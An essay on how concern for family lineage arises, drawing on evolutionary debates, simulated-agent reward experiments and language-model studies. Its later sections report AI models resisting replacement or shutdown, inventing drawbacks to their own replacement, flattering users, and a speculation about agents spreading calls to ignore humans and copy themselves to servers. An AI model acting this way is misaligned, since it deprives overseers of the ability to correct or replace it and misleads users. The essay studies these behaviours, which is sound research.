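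dynomight's comparison between the aims and their result is more useful than the average. People still pursue most of the aims energetically, but pursuing them no longer leads to as many children as possible. He regards sperm and egg donation as an enormous miss, because it is the most effective way to spread one's genes and has almost nothing to do with the seven aims. On the other hand, contraception did not end childbearing, as it might have done if people had wanted only sex.

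A reader of dynomight noticed that most people would happily eat a sweet that tasted the same but had no calories, yet taking a pill for the joys of parenthood instead of having a child seems deeply wrong to them. This suggests that they want an actual child as well as the feelings a child brings. An inherited wish for a child could explain why they reject the pill, but so could a norm against such substitutes, and the reader himself mentioned cultural taboos.

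dynomight gives culture much of the credit for the reproductive motivation that remains. Many people's parents raised them with values that lead to having children and passing on the same values. He thinks he would want children less if he had grown up where people considered babies gauche, and more in a community that saw them as the purpose of life. This is a guess about himself, but it fits the Haredi and Brazilian evidence. If he is right, even his score of 7 for parenting partly measures norms, and we can't treat all of it as an achievement of genetic selection.

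### Cannell's case that evolution succeeded

Jacob Cannell thinks the discussion has been too gloomy. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he judges evolution's success by how many copies of human genes exist. He estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well by that measure as a typical great ape species. He would count it as a failure if intelligence had made people stop reproducing and die out, and he notes that nobody has found the ruins of an earlier intelligent species that did so.

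The main objection, from a commenter, is that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, which can happen while a population shrinks. Suppose women without a certain gene raise 2.4 children each while the gene is rare, but only 1.6 once nearly everyone has it. If carriers always raise 10 per cent more, the gene keeps spreading, but once everyone has it, women raise 1.76 children each and the population declines. A large population is therefore a poor guide to what selection favoured. Cannell answered that the exact measure doesn't matter, because humans have not failed by any reasonable one.

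Both sides are right about their own question. Human genes have spread over the earth, and most people don't do what would spread their own genes furthest. But we can't infer what people want from either fact. A population can grow because fewer children die, even while parents want smaller families. One participant in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* made the related point that genes have been copied very successfully without people having to make that their goal.

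Cannell asks what else could have been "driving the nobility of old, with all their talk of bloodlines and legacies", and suggests a deep drive to procreate that varies between people. He adds that if other motives failed too often, genes for consciously pursuing descendants would become more common. Research on heritable fertility suggests this could well happen in the future, but it is a weaker explanation of the past.

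Noble families are also doubtful evidence for an inherited drive. As with ancestor worship, property is a simpler explanation, because a family needed an heir to keep its title and estate. A nobleman who cared about genetic descendants would value his illegitimate children as much as his heir, and his daughters' children as much as his heir's children. Historians could test Cannell's explanation by looking at how nobles treated these children where the law let them choose.

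### If lineage concern is innate, and if it is learned

If people inherit a concern for lineage, selection can do more than Pope supposes, because it can lead people to value an abstract idea that they have to learn, even though they never find out whether their line continued. Soares would still be right that people don't pursue fitness, since a family line is not a set of genes. But selection would have come much closer to making people want fitness than their use of condoms suggests, and we might be slightly more hopeful that we could give an AI system an abstract aim by choosing its rewards in training.

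If people learn from norms to care about children, lineage and legacy, the same innate rewards would lead to different values in a community that admired something else, so a designer who copied only the rewards could not expect to get the same values. dynomight worries about this in AI systems that learn from one another. He expects ideas that encourage copying to spread best among these systems, whatever aims the systems' designers chose.

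The adoption of heirs, the weak interest in sperm donation and the rarity of active ancestor worship among foragers all fit a learned concern better than an inherited concern for genetic descent. The evidence so far is not decisive, because it is also compatible with a weak inherited tendency that norms strengthen. Simulations in which the rewards evolve can show which of the two mechanisms selection can produce, but not which it produced in humans.

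Neither answer settles what will happen with AI. Pope thinks we can learn almost nothing about AI from human evolution, because developers adjust a system's behaviour directly instead of designing rewards and waiting a generation. Payor replied that the usual training method, which makes many small changes to a network's settings, is like evolution in that it can't adjust values separately. It keeps whatever works slightly better, so it might also produce a jumble of motives. Learning more about human families won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about how training works.

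Some former donors and other men now learn from DNA tests that they have adult children they never knew about, and how they respond is evidence about what humans want. These children share half the man's genes, but he did not raise them, and most communities don't expect him to treat them as heirs. If men inherit a concern for genetic descent, we would expect many to want these children in their wills, even before meeting them or if other relatives object. If the concern comes from norms, we would expect most to be curious about these children but leave the house to the children they raised.

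## Simulated agents: when evolution chooses the rewards

Researchers can't rerun human evolution to see whether people would still come to care about their family line, but they can run something similar with simulated agents. These agents start life with fixed rewards and learn how to behave from them. The simulations use two-level optimisation, which Pope thinks also describes human evolution.

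### The reward that teaches best

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which rewards a designer should give an agent that has to learn for itself. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, later expressed the answer as an equation, which in simplified form is

r* = arg max E[F(h)], over all r in R

R is the set of reward functions the agent could have. To evaluate a reward function r, we pick a random environment, let the agent learn in it for one lifetime using r, and record everything that happens as the history h. The fitness function F scores that history, for example by counting the agent's children. E[F(h)] is the average score over many environments and lifetimes, and r* is the reward function with the highest average.

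R also includes fitness itself as a reward function. If fitness is the number of children, this function gives 1 at each birth and 0 at all other times. The best reward function in R can't do worse than this one, because the search includes it.

It can do much better, because births are too rare for a woman to learn much from them. Under the learning rule used earlier for approval, with a learning rate of 0.2, a woman who at first placed no value on giving birth would value it at only 0.67 after five births, when she might be nearly too old for a sixth. Feeding the children she already had would bring her no reward.

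Delay makes learning even harder. The agents in these experiments discount a reward by 1% for each step of delay. If each step is a day, a birth 270 days away is worth about 7% as much as an immediate one, and a grandchild born 25 years from now is worth almost nothing.

### Inherited goals in a world of carnivores

*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes an early simulated world in which agents inherited their goals. The agents looked for plants to eat, avoided carnivores and could hide in trees. Each had two small neural networks. The action network chose where to move, and the evaluation network scored how good the agent's situation was. If the score rose after a move, the agent became more likely to make that move again. An agent's evaluation network never changed during its life, but its offspring inherited a slightly altered copy.

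Ackley and Littman reported that learning and evolution together were more successful than either alone. They published no statistical tests and left out many details of the program. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the simulated world and ran each version 4,000 times, stopping each run after 2,000 steps if any agents were still alive.

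| Agents | Average survival of the population (steps) | Populations alive at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 12% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 9% |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 3% |
| Random movement | 864 | 3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2% |

The combination of evolution and learning again did best, but it lasted only 6 per cent longer than learning alone. Evolution without learning did worse than moving at random. Selection may have needed more than 2,000 steps to produce good goals.

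The type of learner mattered more than inheritance. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable rules, agents that only learned outlasted neural agents that both learned and evolved. This experiment therefore only modestly supports the idea that inherited goals help. It also had no families in which agents could care for one another.

### Thirst, boxes and worms

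Singh and colleagues tried thousands of reward functions and kept the one that led to the highest fitness, without simulating evolution. In their first world, a six-by-six grid, food was in one corner and water in another. An agent gained fitness for every step on which it wasn't hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat.

Researchers tested 3,240 reward functions in simulated agents, each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The best gave −0.05 to an agent that was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 to one that was only hungry, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone also penalised thirst. But if avoiding thirst was too rewarding, agents drank so much that they didn't eat enough.

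Approval could play the same role in human life as water does in the simulated world. It doesn't produce children by itself, but someone nobody likes may struggle to find a partner or get help with a baby. A person who wants approval too much may, like the agents that kept drinking, neglect what approval was useful for.

In a second world, the food was in boxes, and an agent had to eat as soon as it opened one, or the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty until halfway through an agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized opening a box slightly less than anything else a hungry agent did, so agents spent the first half of their lives opening boxes. When food appeared, they had already learned how to get it, while agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn.

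The largest difference appeared in a third simulated world, where a worm lay at the end of one of three corridors and the agent could see it only on reaching it. Each time the agent ate the worm, another appeared in a different corridor. Agents rewarded only for eating ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, because they kept expecting food where they had found it before. Agents that moved at random ate 61. The best reward function mainly rewarded agents for doing things they had not done recently, and agents with it ate 409.

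### Better planners need less help

The worm agents did badly with fitness as their reward because they could not keep track of where the worm might be. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested how the best reward depends on such limits. In its experiment, the agent could see the worm, but the number of steps it could plan ahead varied from zero to nine. Planning eight steps ahead was always enough to reach food.

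Agents that could plan eight or more steps ahead did as well with a reward for eating as with any other, and agents that could not plan at all moved at random whatever their reward. For agents in between, a reward for novelty helped a great deal, sometimes as much as planning two steps further ahead.

Singh and colleagues quote two economists, Samuelson and Swinkels, who reached a similar conclusion about people. For someone who fully understood how the world worked, the aim "maximize the expected number of your descendants" would serve fitness better than wanting food and sex, but for anyone who knows less, it helps to want those intermediate things too.

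This means the direct genetic account could still be right. As our ancestors became better at planning, wanting descendants would have become more useful to them, so selection might have strengthened that wish. But the agents in Sorg and colleagues' experiment needed to look only eight steps ahead in a tiny grid, whereas nobody can plan reliably for great-grandchildren.

### What to inherit and what to learn

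In these worlds, the best reward function reflects what is the same everywhere, and agents learn what differs. Water always mattered to the agents in the first world, so the best reward function penalised thirst. The water's location varied from one life to another, so each agent had to learn it.

The same reasoning suggests which dispositions humans would evolve. A newborn needs feeding in every society, but whether a family lasts longer by keeping or selling its land depends on the place. Suppose keeping the land is the better choice in a share p of places, and that a family gains 1 unit of fitness for choosing well and none otherwise. People who inherit a liking for land always keep it, so their average fitness is p. People who inherit a liking for approval do what their neighbours approve of, so their average fitness is q if the neighbours are right with probability q.

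Selection then favours the liking for approval if q is greater than p. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.8, approval is the better guide, but if the neighbours are right only half the time, selection favours the inherited liking for land. For feeding a newborn, p might be 0.99, so neighbours would have to be right more than 99% of the time for approval to do better. On the combined account, this is a reason to expect an inherited response to babies alongside a learned concern for lineage. Selection among families could raise q by removing customs that led to bad advice, but only slowly.

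The calculation also assumes that genes can attach a reward to land. In all these experiments, the designers decided which features of the world a reward could depend on. The search found a penalty for thirst because they had included thirst among those features. No search could have found a reward for continuing a family, which they had not included.

### Agents that evolved to value others' success

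In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2018), Wang, Hughes and colleagues let social rewards evolve. Groups of five agents, drawn from a population of 50, played two games. In Cleanup, apples stopped growing unless an agent left the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, and cleaning earned no reward. In Harvest, apples grew back only if agents left other apples nearby unpicked, so picking too many ruined the orchard.

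Each agent earned 1 for every apple it collected. A small "reward network" gave it an extra reward based on how much every player had recently earned. Agents learned to play from both rewards, while evolution adjusted the network according to apples collected, minus penalties.

| Extra reward | Partners | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Group reward near 0 | Group reward about 400 |
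| None | Cooperative agents grouped together | No better | No better |
| Each agent has its own network | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| Each agent has its own network | Cooperative agents grouped together | Much better | Much better |
| The whole group shares one network | Random | Much better | Much better |

When each agent had its own network and random partners, the networks mostly evolved to be selfish, because an agent that cleaned the water fed four others who didn't. Shared networks avoided this problem because they were selected on the whole group's earnings. In Cleanup, the shared network that evolved mostly just made other players' gains rewarding. Harvest seemed to need something more complicated, perhaps because agents also had to stop one another from taking too much.

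Families resemble the successful conditions in two ways. Relatives tend to carry the same genes, and they live together, so cooperative people often live with cooperative relatives. Rewards for helping kin might therefore evolve in a similar way, but Wang and colleagues left kin selection to future work. They suggest that a shared network could also represent a cultural norm that spreads when the groups that hold it succeed. Their result therefore fits genetic and cultural explanations equally well.

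The agents knew exactly what the others had earned and evolved to value those earnings, not the others' approval. In the same way, someone might be glad of a friend's good harvest without caring what the friend thinks of him. Wang and colleagues suggest replacing the agents' perfect knowledge of earnings with something like a smile or a frown. That would be closer to approval, especially if agents could smile or frown at one another's actions.

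Researchers can also infer rewards from behaviour. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a method for estimating how much each agent values the others' welfare, from −1 for an agent that wants to harm them to 1 for one that values their welfare as much as its own. The method assumes that an agent gives all the others the same weight, so it could not detect that a mother cares more about her own child than about a neighbour's.

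### Learning to punish over a harmless berry

Agents can learn from approval and disapproval only if others express them. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied how agents learn to enforce rules. Their agents gathered several kinds of berries, one of them poisonous. The poison acted after a delay, so the agents had trouble connecting the harm with the berry.

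The agents learned to avoid the harmful food better if eating it was taboo, meaning that other agents punished those who ate it. Like a neighbour's objection to poor farming, the punishment came sooner than the harm, so it was easier to learn from.

The researchers then added a second taboo, against a harmless berry. The new rule protected nobody and deprived the agents of safe food, yet the group did better. Enforcing it gave the agents more practice in punishing and obeying, which also helped with the taboo on the poisonous berry. In an earlier version of the work, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020) reported better outcomes in the middle stages of learning. The benefit may therefore be temporary, but a human community always has children who are still learning its rules.

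*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. If pointless rules are no burden to follow, groups with more of them get higher payoffs. One possible reason is that pointless rules give newcomers more evidence of whether the group enforces its rules. If people break each rule about once a month, adding nine pointless rules to a village's one important rule lets a newcomer see the group react to about ten violations a month instead of one. The newcomer then learns much sooner what happens to people who break the important rule.

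These results suggest that agents can learn to enforce a rule whether or not it does any good. If people learn in the same way, a community could come to pity the childless or honour the founder's grave without ever gaining from it. So we can't assume that a norm about heirs survived because it helped the families that followed it. It might have survived because it came with useful norms, or because practice in enforcing it made the useful norms easier to keep.

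This explanation works best for rules that are easy to follow, such as where to place the ancestors' tablets or which grandson gets which name. A rule that every couple must raise a son demands far more, so the practice people get in enforcing it is unlikely to justify the burden. The researchers chose both taboos in the berry experiment, so it doesn't explain where arbitrary rules come from or why so many communities settled on rules about heirs.

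### A value that stops changing when nobody is there

Under the simple learning rule for approval, a man who often thinks about heirs and gets no response should gradually stop caring about them. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an essay on how future AI systems might learn what to want, suggests why this might not happen. It proposes that people learn compassion when others are physically present, with the help of inborn detectors for faces and voices. The learning stops when nobody is there, but thoughts about people can still trigger the learned compassion. Someone can therefore feel bad about the suffering of strangers they will never meet.

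If the same were true of lineage, the learning rate α would be zero whenever a person was alone. Someone could then think about heirs often in private without valuing them less, and the wish for heirs would weaken only when other people met it with indifference.

The essay also gives a reason why such a pause might be useful. A learner that never stops adjusting its desires comes to want whatever triggers the reward, including things the reward was not meant for. A man who learned this way might find that talking about his heirs earns as much praise as providing for them, and stop providing for them.

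This is a hypothesis about the brain, and the essay doesn't simulate it. It also concerns compassion, which is more obviously linked to faces and voices than lineage is. But the hypothesis is specific enough to build into simulated agents.

### An experiment that would compare the explanations

None of the simulations described here combines innate rewards for kin, a liking for approval and inherited norms in one population. An experiment combining them could use a small world like Ackley and Littman's, with households, fields and helpless infants. Agents would learn during their lives, have children and die. The condition of the fields they left would affect whether members of their household survived two generations later, so selection could act on what agents did for descendants they never met.

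On each step, an agent would receive the reward

r = food + a × infant + b × kin + c × approval + d × house + e × stone

"Infant" is 1 if a nearby baby has just been fed, and "kin" is any gain to someone the agent grew up with. "Approval" is positive when others react well to the agent and negative when they react badly. "House" is the agent's estimate of the chance that its household will outlast it. "Stone" is the colour of the nearest stone, which affects nothing. The weights a to e would start at zero, and children would inherit them with small random changes. The researchers could use the weight on "stone" to measure how far a weight drifts by chance, and conclude that selection had favoured another weight only if that weight had moved further.

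Each agent would also carry a list of actions it approved of, copied from its parents or neighbours. The researchers would vary three things: whether the weights on infants, kin and house could evolve, whether the weight on approval could evolve, and whether children copied norms or received them at random. With 200 populations in each of the eight resulting conditions, the experiment would need 1,600 runs, each lasting many generations. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo completed 32,000 runs of their world, though those runs were shorter.

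Each of the four dispositions would need its own measure. The researchers could record how often agents fed a baby in front of them, how much more they gave to kin than to equally helpful strangers, how much effort childless agents put into having a child, and how well old agents looked after a field they would never harvest again. They would then stop evolution and put copies of the agents into new situations.

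| Test | Direct genetic | Social reinforcement | Cultural selection | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which weights rise when all can evolve | Infant, kin and house | Approval | No firm prediction; norms for keeping the house spread | Approval, perhaps infant and kin, but not house |
| Agents grow up without approval | All four dispositions appear | None appears | Old agents neglect the field | Infant care may appear; old agents neglect the field |
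| Children receive norms at random | Old agents still tend the field | They tend it only where others approve | Tending becomes less common | Tending becomes less common, but still follows approval |
| Agents move to an indifferent village | Little change | Concern for the house fades | Concern fades as new generations copy the village | Concern fades quickly in the young and slowly in the old |
| The village prefers an unrelated heir to the agent's own child | They choose the child | They choose the heir | They choose the heir if houses with that rule have lasted | They choose the heir, even if they are fond of the child |

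The combined account would produce the difference between young and old in the fourth row only if agents learned more slowly as they aged. The researchers should test agents with and without this slowing, to avoid building in the result they hope to find. In half the populations, agents could also stop learning about approval when alone, as the essay on desires suggests. These agents' concern for the house should then persist when they are alone but still fade among indifferent neighbours.

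The researchers could add a taboo on a harmless plant in half the villages. If the berry result extends to lineage, agents in those villages should learn to enforce their norms about heirs sooner.

The most important measurement is the weight on the house, but how to interpret it depends on how agents learn about the house. In the simplest version, every agent has a built-in signal for whether its household will last, and a gene can easily attach a reward to that signal. In a harder version, each agent has to form the idea for itself in a network that learns. The idea may end up in a different part of the network in each agent, so a gene that rewards activity in one part could make one agent care about its house and another care about something unrelated, such as the weather. If the weight on the house rose only in the simplest version, Pope would be right that selection has trouble attaching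 rewards to learned ideas. If a concern for the house evolved without approval in the harder version too, an inherited concern for lineage would be much more plausible.

The designers could still get almost any result they wanted by changing how good the neighbours' judgement is. They should therefore vary how often keeping the field is the better choice (p) and how often the neighbours are right about it (q), and report where the outcome changes. The simple calculation predicts that approval replaces an inherited liking for land when q exceeds p. If the weight on the house rose even where neighbours were nearly always right, the combined account would lose its main basis for predicting that concern for lineage is learned.

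## Language models: which values pass from people to machines

The agents in those simulations learned only from their own experience in small artificial worlds. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a huge amount of human writing, including lullabies, wills, family sagas and letters to advice columnists about grandchildren. Its developers then train it further on people's judgements of its answers. The model has no body, childhood or relatives, so we can use it to see which parts of human experience a learner can lack and still pick up human values.

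### What each account predicts for a machine

According to the direct genetic account, parents care for babies because they inherit a reward that babies trigger. A language model that has read many descriptions of parental love has no such reward. On this account, the model could describe what a father feels when his daughter has a fever, just as a person born without a sense of smell can learn which flowers are fragrant, but it would not care whether she recovered. Developers who wanted a model to care would have to build in a reward for caring.

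If the social reinforcement account is right, developers can use feedback to instil almost any value, including some that natural selection would never have favoured, such as a willingness to be replaced by a better model. The risk is that feedback instead trains the model to pursue approval, much as a pupil who wants high marks may learn what the examiner likes to read rather than history.

On the cultural selection account, people learn what to value from norms. People write down much of what they praise and condemn, so a model that imitates their writing should pick up their norms about children and heirs. Models can also learn from text that other models wrote. The norms they copied most often would then become common among models, even if no person approved of them.

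The combined account predicts that feedback and norms work together. Suppose developers trained one copy of a model on ratings from a community that honours people who keep family land, and another on ratings from a community that finds such loyalty foolish. The two copies should give different advice to a farmer who is thinking of selling. They should also differ on questions the raters never saw, such as whether to close a family shop.

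It is hard to tell whether a model has a value or can only describe it. A model can write a moving paragraph about grandmothers because its training data contains many. Its choices are better evidence of its values than its descriptions, especially in unfamiliar situations where it has no stock answer to repeat. Most of the experiments described below record choices in written scenarios, which are stronger evidence than stated attitudes but weaker than what a model does when it controls real tools.

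### How developers train a model

In the first stage, pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a text. After "She left the house to her", it might give "daughter" a probability of 0.25. If the author did write "daughter", the model's error is

−ln 0.25 = 1.39

If the model gave the correct next word a probability of 0.5, the error would be 0.69. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. After training on a vast amount of text, the model predicts well who leaves what to whom.

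Pretraining resembles imitation, but children choose whom to copy and, if Rigoli and Lennon are right, may come to want what those people want. Pretraining makes a model better at predicting misers, murderers and devoted grandmothers alike. The model can then continue a text in almost any character's voice, and pretraining gives it no particular tendency to favor the grandmother's.

Developers next collect feedback. People, or another model standing in for them, read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. From many such choices, the developers build a reward model, which gives each answer a score r such that

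probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, raters should prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that score higher.

Feedback from raters is the closest thing to approval in a language model's training, but it works even if the model doesn't like approval. A smile changes a child's behaviour because she notices and enjoys it, whereas the training program changes the model's weights directly, whether or not anything in the model represents the rater's pleasure.

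Some developers also write a document of principles for their models. A model can compare its answers with the document and revise those that conflict, and the developers can train it on the revisions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its document a constitution. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Model Spec that rules out self-preservation as an end in itself (Hao and Ho, 2026, *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*). Such documents resemble the written norms of a religious community, but a developer can replace one in an afternoon, without having to wait for people to change their minds, as a village would.

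Most models also stop learning from approval when developers release them, because their weights then stay fixed. In the learning rule used earlier for the boy who talked about heirs, this means α is zero. A model that learned to praise family loyalty may adapt within a conversation, but it will start the next one unchanged. Even a million indifferent users would not weaken the value unless developers trained the model again on those users' reactions.

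A model also lacks the experiences that teach people who their family is, since nobody nursed it or grew up beside it. Two copies of a model have identical weights, so by analogy with Hamilton's rule their relatedness would be 1. But models have no long history in which copies that helped one another left more copies.

### Learning to please

Feedback can teach a model to please people at the expense of accuracy, even if the raters value accuracy. Suppose raters choose an accurate answer over an inaccurate one 80 per cent of the time (odds of 4 to 1), and a flattering answer over an equally accurate plain one 90 per cent of the time (9 to 1). If the reward model's scores add these two effects together, a flattering but inaccurate answer beats a plain and accurate one at odds of 9 to 4, or 69 per cent of the time.

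AI researchers call this kind of flattery sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it praised and agreed with users too readily. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Sycophancy fits the prediction that a learner may pick up whatever earns approval instead of the value that approval was meant to teach. But it doesn't establish that the model seeks approval, because the model may only have a habit of agreeing. To find out, researchers could tell a model that an examiner who dislikes flattery will read its reply to a boastful user. The model should flatter the user less if it seeks approval, but as much as before if it is only acting out of habit.

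### Small lessons with wide effects

Developers can train a model on only a small share of the situations it will meet, so they need its values to carry over to the rest. Sometimes the effects of training spread much further than they intended. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2025 in which training on a narrow task made models behave badly in many others. Hao and Ho describe a study in which models trained only to claim consciousness also developed preferences about shutdown, memory and monitoring.

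Hao and Ho's experiment comes closest to testing concern for lineage. They trained five models on short dialogues that defined "I", with 1,200 dialogues for each of five definitions. One definition identified the model with its exact weights, and another with its family of earlier versions and successors. The dialogues stated when the self they defined would end, but expressed no wish for it to continue.

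The models then read scenarios. In one, a maintainer proposed permanently removing a feature of the system, which would not affect the system's performance, and the model could approve or reject the plan. In another, the model ranked features for transfer to a second system. The table compares the models before and after this training.

| What "I" meant | Change in rejecting a plan to end it (percentage points) | Change in ranking it first to keep (percentage points) | Answers that called an identical system "me" |
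|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | +45 | +74 | 70% |
| The running process | +52 | +45 | 0% |
| The model family | +27 | +55 | 39% |
| The goal | +8 | +46 | 80% |
| The preferences | +24 | +4 | 83% |

The feature representing family was an archive of earlier versions. Before training, the models almost never chose it as one of the three features they could keep. Exposure to a great deal of text about human ancestors had evidently not led them to treat their own predecessors as worth preserving.

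Learning that "I" meant the family made the models protect it, and also made them more willing to let a maintainer replace their weights, goals or preferences, with rejections falling by 17 to 35 points. After training, they approved of their own shutdown 74 per cent of the time if an identical system would take over, up from 47 per cent. If the replacement was unrelated, approval fell from 58 to 28 per cent. In this respect, the trained models were more like the Chinese families who wanted a nephew as heir than the Japanese houses that accepted a stranger.

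The dialogues did not praise survival, so the models' tendency to protect themselves probably came from earlier training. In human writing, nearly all people, gods and talking animals try to stay alive. A model that learns what it is can infer from this pattern what it should protect. This supports the idea that text can transmit values as well as facts. But the models were choosing between options in a written scenario, and they may only have been working out what a character with that identity would do.

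Hao and Ho also report that models with these self-descriptions, when given control over a successor, tended to build it as their own continuation. The same result in models that actually train their successors would be much stronger evidence of something like concern for lineage.

### Successors and relatives

Feedback may teach models to deny any wish to survive without changing how they decide. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, therefore looked for inconsistent decisions. They gave 23 models 1,000 fictional comparisons between a system in use and a replacement that was slightly better on average. Each model judged each comparison twice, once as the system in use and once as the replacement.

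The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it played that system, but replacing it when it played the new one. Thirteen of the 23 models did this more than 40 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did it 3.5 per cent of the time, and a version of Grok 4 did it 77.7 per cent. Models often invented drawbacks to switching when they played the old system, then dismissed those drawbacks when they played the new one.

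A model that decided at random would also reverse its decision this way 25 per cent of the time, but it would argue against its own role in both cases just as often. Migliarini and colleagues found that second pattern extremely rare, so chance cannot explain the bias. Role-playing might, because the models had each role only for the length of a prompt and may have argued for it as a lawyer argues for a client, without being attached to it.

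The bias changes easily. Qwen3-8B, a small model, reversed its decision in 86 per cent of comparisons when it answered at once, but in 42 per cent when it reasoned first. Describing the successor as a continuation of the model reduced the bias, while describing it as a competitor increased it. Researchers have also reported models resisting shutdown in tests, though critics think conflicting instructions may explain this.

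Models that judge other models' work show a kind of favouritism towards relatives, even though no one's survival is at stake. *Preference Leakage* (2025) had judges evaluate answers from "student" models trained on text written by another model. On its measure of bias, judges favoured students by an average of 19.3 per cent if the text came from a model derived from the judge, and by 8.9 per cent if it came from a different model in the judge's series.

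This is probably because these students write in ways the judge prefers. Similar style then works like a kin cue, because it tends to accompany common descent. But the comparison with human kin ends there, since preferring familiar prose doesn't involve caring what happens to the student.

### A love of cats passed on through numbers

A model can even acquire a trait from text that doesn't mention it. In a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, described by Nief and colleagues, researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything besides numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The teacher and student had started as the same model. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes wrote enthusiastically about cats.

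A student model that learns to match a teacher model's lists of numbers can also pick up the teacher's favourite animal. This looks more like biological inheritance than teaching, because a person couldn't learn to love cats from a friend's lists of numbers. One hypothesis is that a model cannot make certain numbers more likely without also making certain unrelated words more likely, such as the name of an animal.

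Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile in the models they could examine. It appeared when they trained a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, they trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training, and in 13 per cent when there were no instructions. The original model mentioned them in 9 per cent.

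Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't disclose the method it uses to train models for outside researchers, so the explanation by Nief and colleagues may not apply to those models. At least in the models Nief and colleagues examined, the effect would be a poor way to preserve a value over many generations, because a change in training method or instructions could end it.

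### Conventions and cooperation among models

To have a culture of their own, models must be able to settle on shared rules. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents, all running on the same model, play a naming game. In each round, two agents each chose a letter. They gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if not. Each agent's memory held only its last five rounds, and it wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

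With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. No letter was better than any other, so a convention can spread through a group even if it benefits the group no more than the alternatives would.

Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when their agents had no preference at first. Given Q and M, for example, agents running on one model initially chose each about equally often. By their third round they chose M about 56 per cent of the time, because they reacted differently to the same mixture of successes and failures depending on which letter had succeeded. The difference grew in later rounds.

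A slight bias in how all people learn could likewise have led many unconnected societies to adopt the same rule, such as preferring sons as heirs, even if the rule never helped families last.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always chose the other letter. The share of these agents needed to convert the rest of the group ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. A small minority that never changes its choice can therefore sometimes change what a group of models does, though choosing a letter in a game involves no sacrifice.

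Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) did involve sacrifice. Groups of 12 agents played a game in which one agent could give resources to another, who received twice the amount given. Partners never met again, but the giver could see how generous the other had recently been. After each generation, the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before forming their own.

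Over ten generations, generosity grew in only three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, and it did not grow reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o agents. In those three Claude runs, first-generation agents gave away at least 50 per cent of their resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. A small difference at the start may have determined which norm later generations inherited.

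These models are now old, so we can learn little about current ones from the ranking. The experiment still illustrates cultural selection, because successful agents' strategies spread when others copied them. But every agent had instructions to accumulate resources, and selection changed only how they pursued that goal.

### What spreads when models copy one another

dynomight imagines robots talking on forums, where messages urging them to ignore humans and copy their code to more servers would flourish. Messages about serving people's wishes would not. Human culture helps to keep people having children, but he sees no obvious counterpart that would keep an AI system true to its designers' goal.

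His worry depends on how easily messages spread. Suppose each agent that repeats a message prompts R others to repeat it, and moderators remove a share f of the copies before anyone responds. The message dies out if

R × (1 − f) < 1

If R is 5, moderators must remove more than 80 per cent of the copies. Content affects spread only by changing R, so a harmless joke and a dangerous instruction could spread equally well.

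Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, offers a partial test. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers the activity of 148,000 agents in the site's first month. Posts that followed a fixed format for creating and trading digital tokens made up 57 per cent of all posts, and 96 per cent of those on 9 February. So a format that was easy to copy did become dominant, but it had nothing to do with escaping human control.

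In other parts of the site, agents complained about the token messages in 305 of the 886 posts that discussed them, which resembles enforcing a norm. Feng and colleagues also report that agents posted more after their most popular post and drifted further from their stated interests, as if responding to approval. But an agent whose most popular post came early, perhaps because the site was new and busy, would show a similar increase in posting even if it ignored votes.

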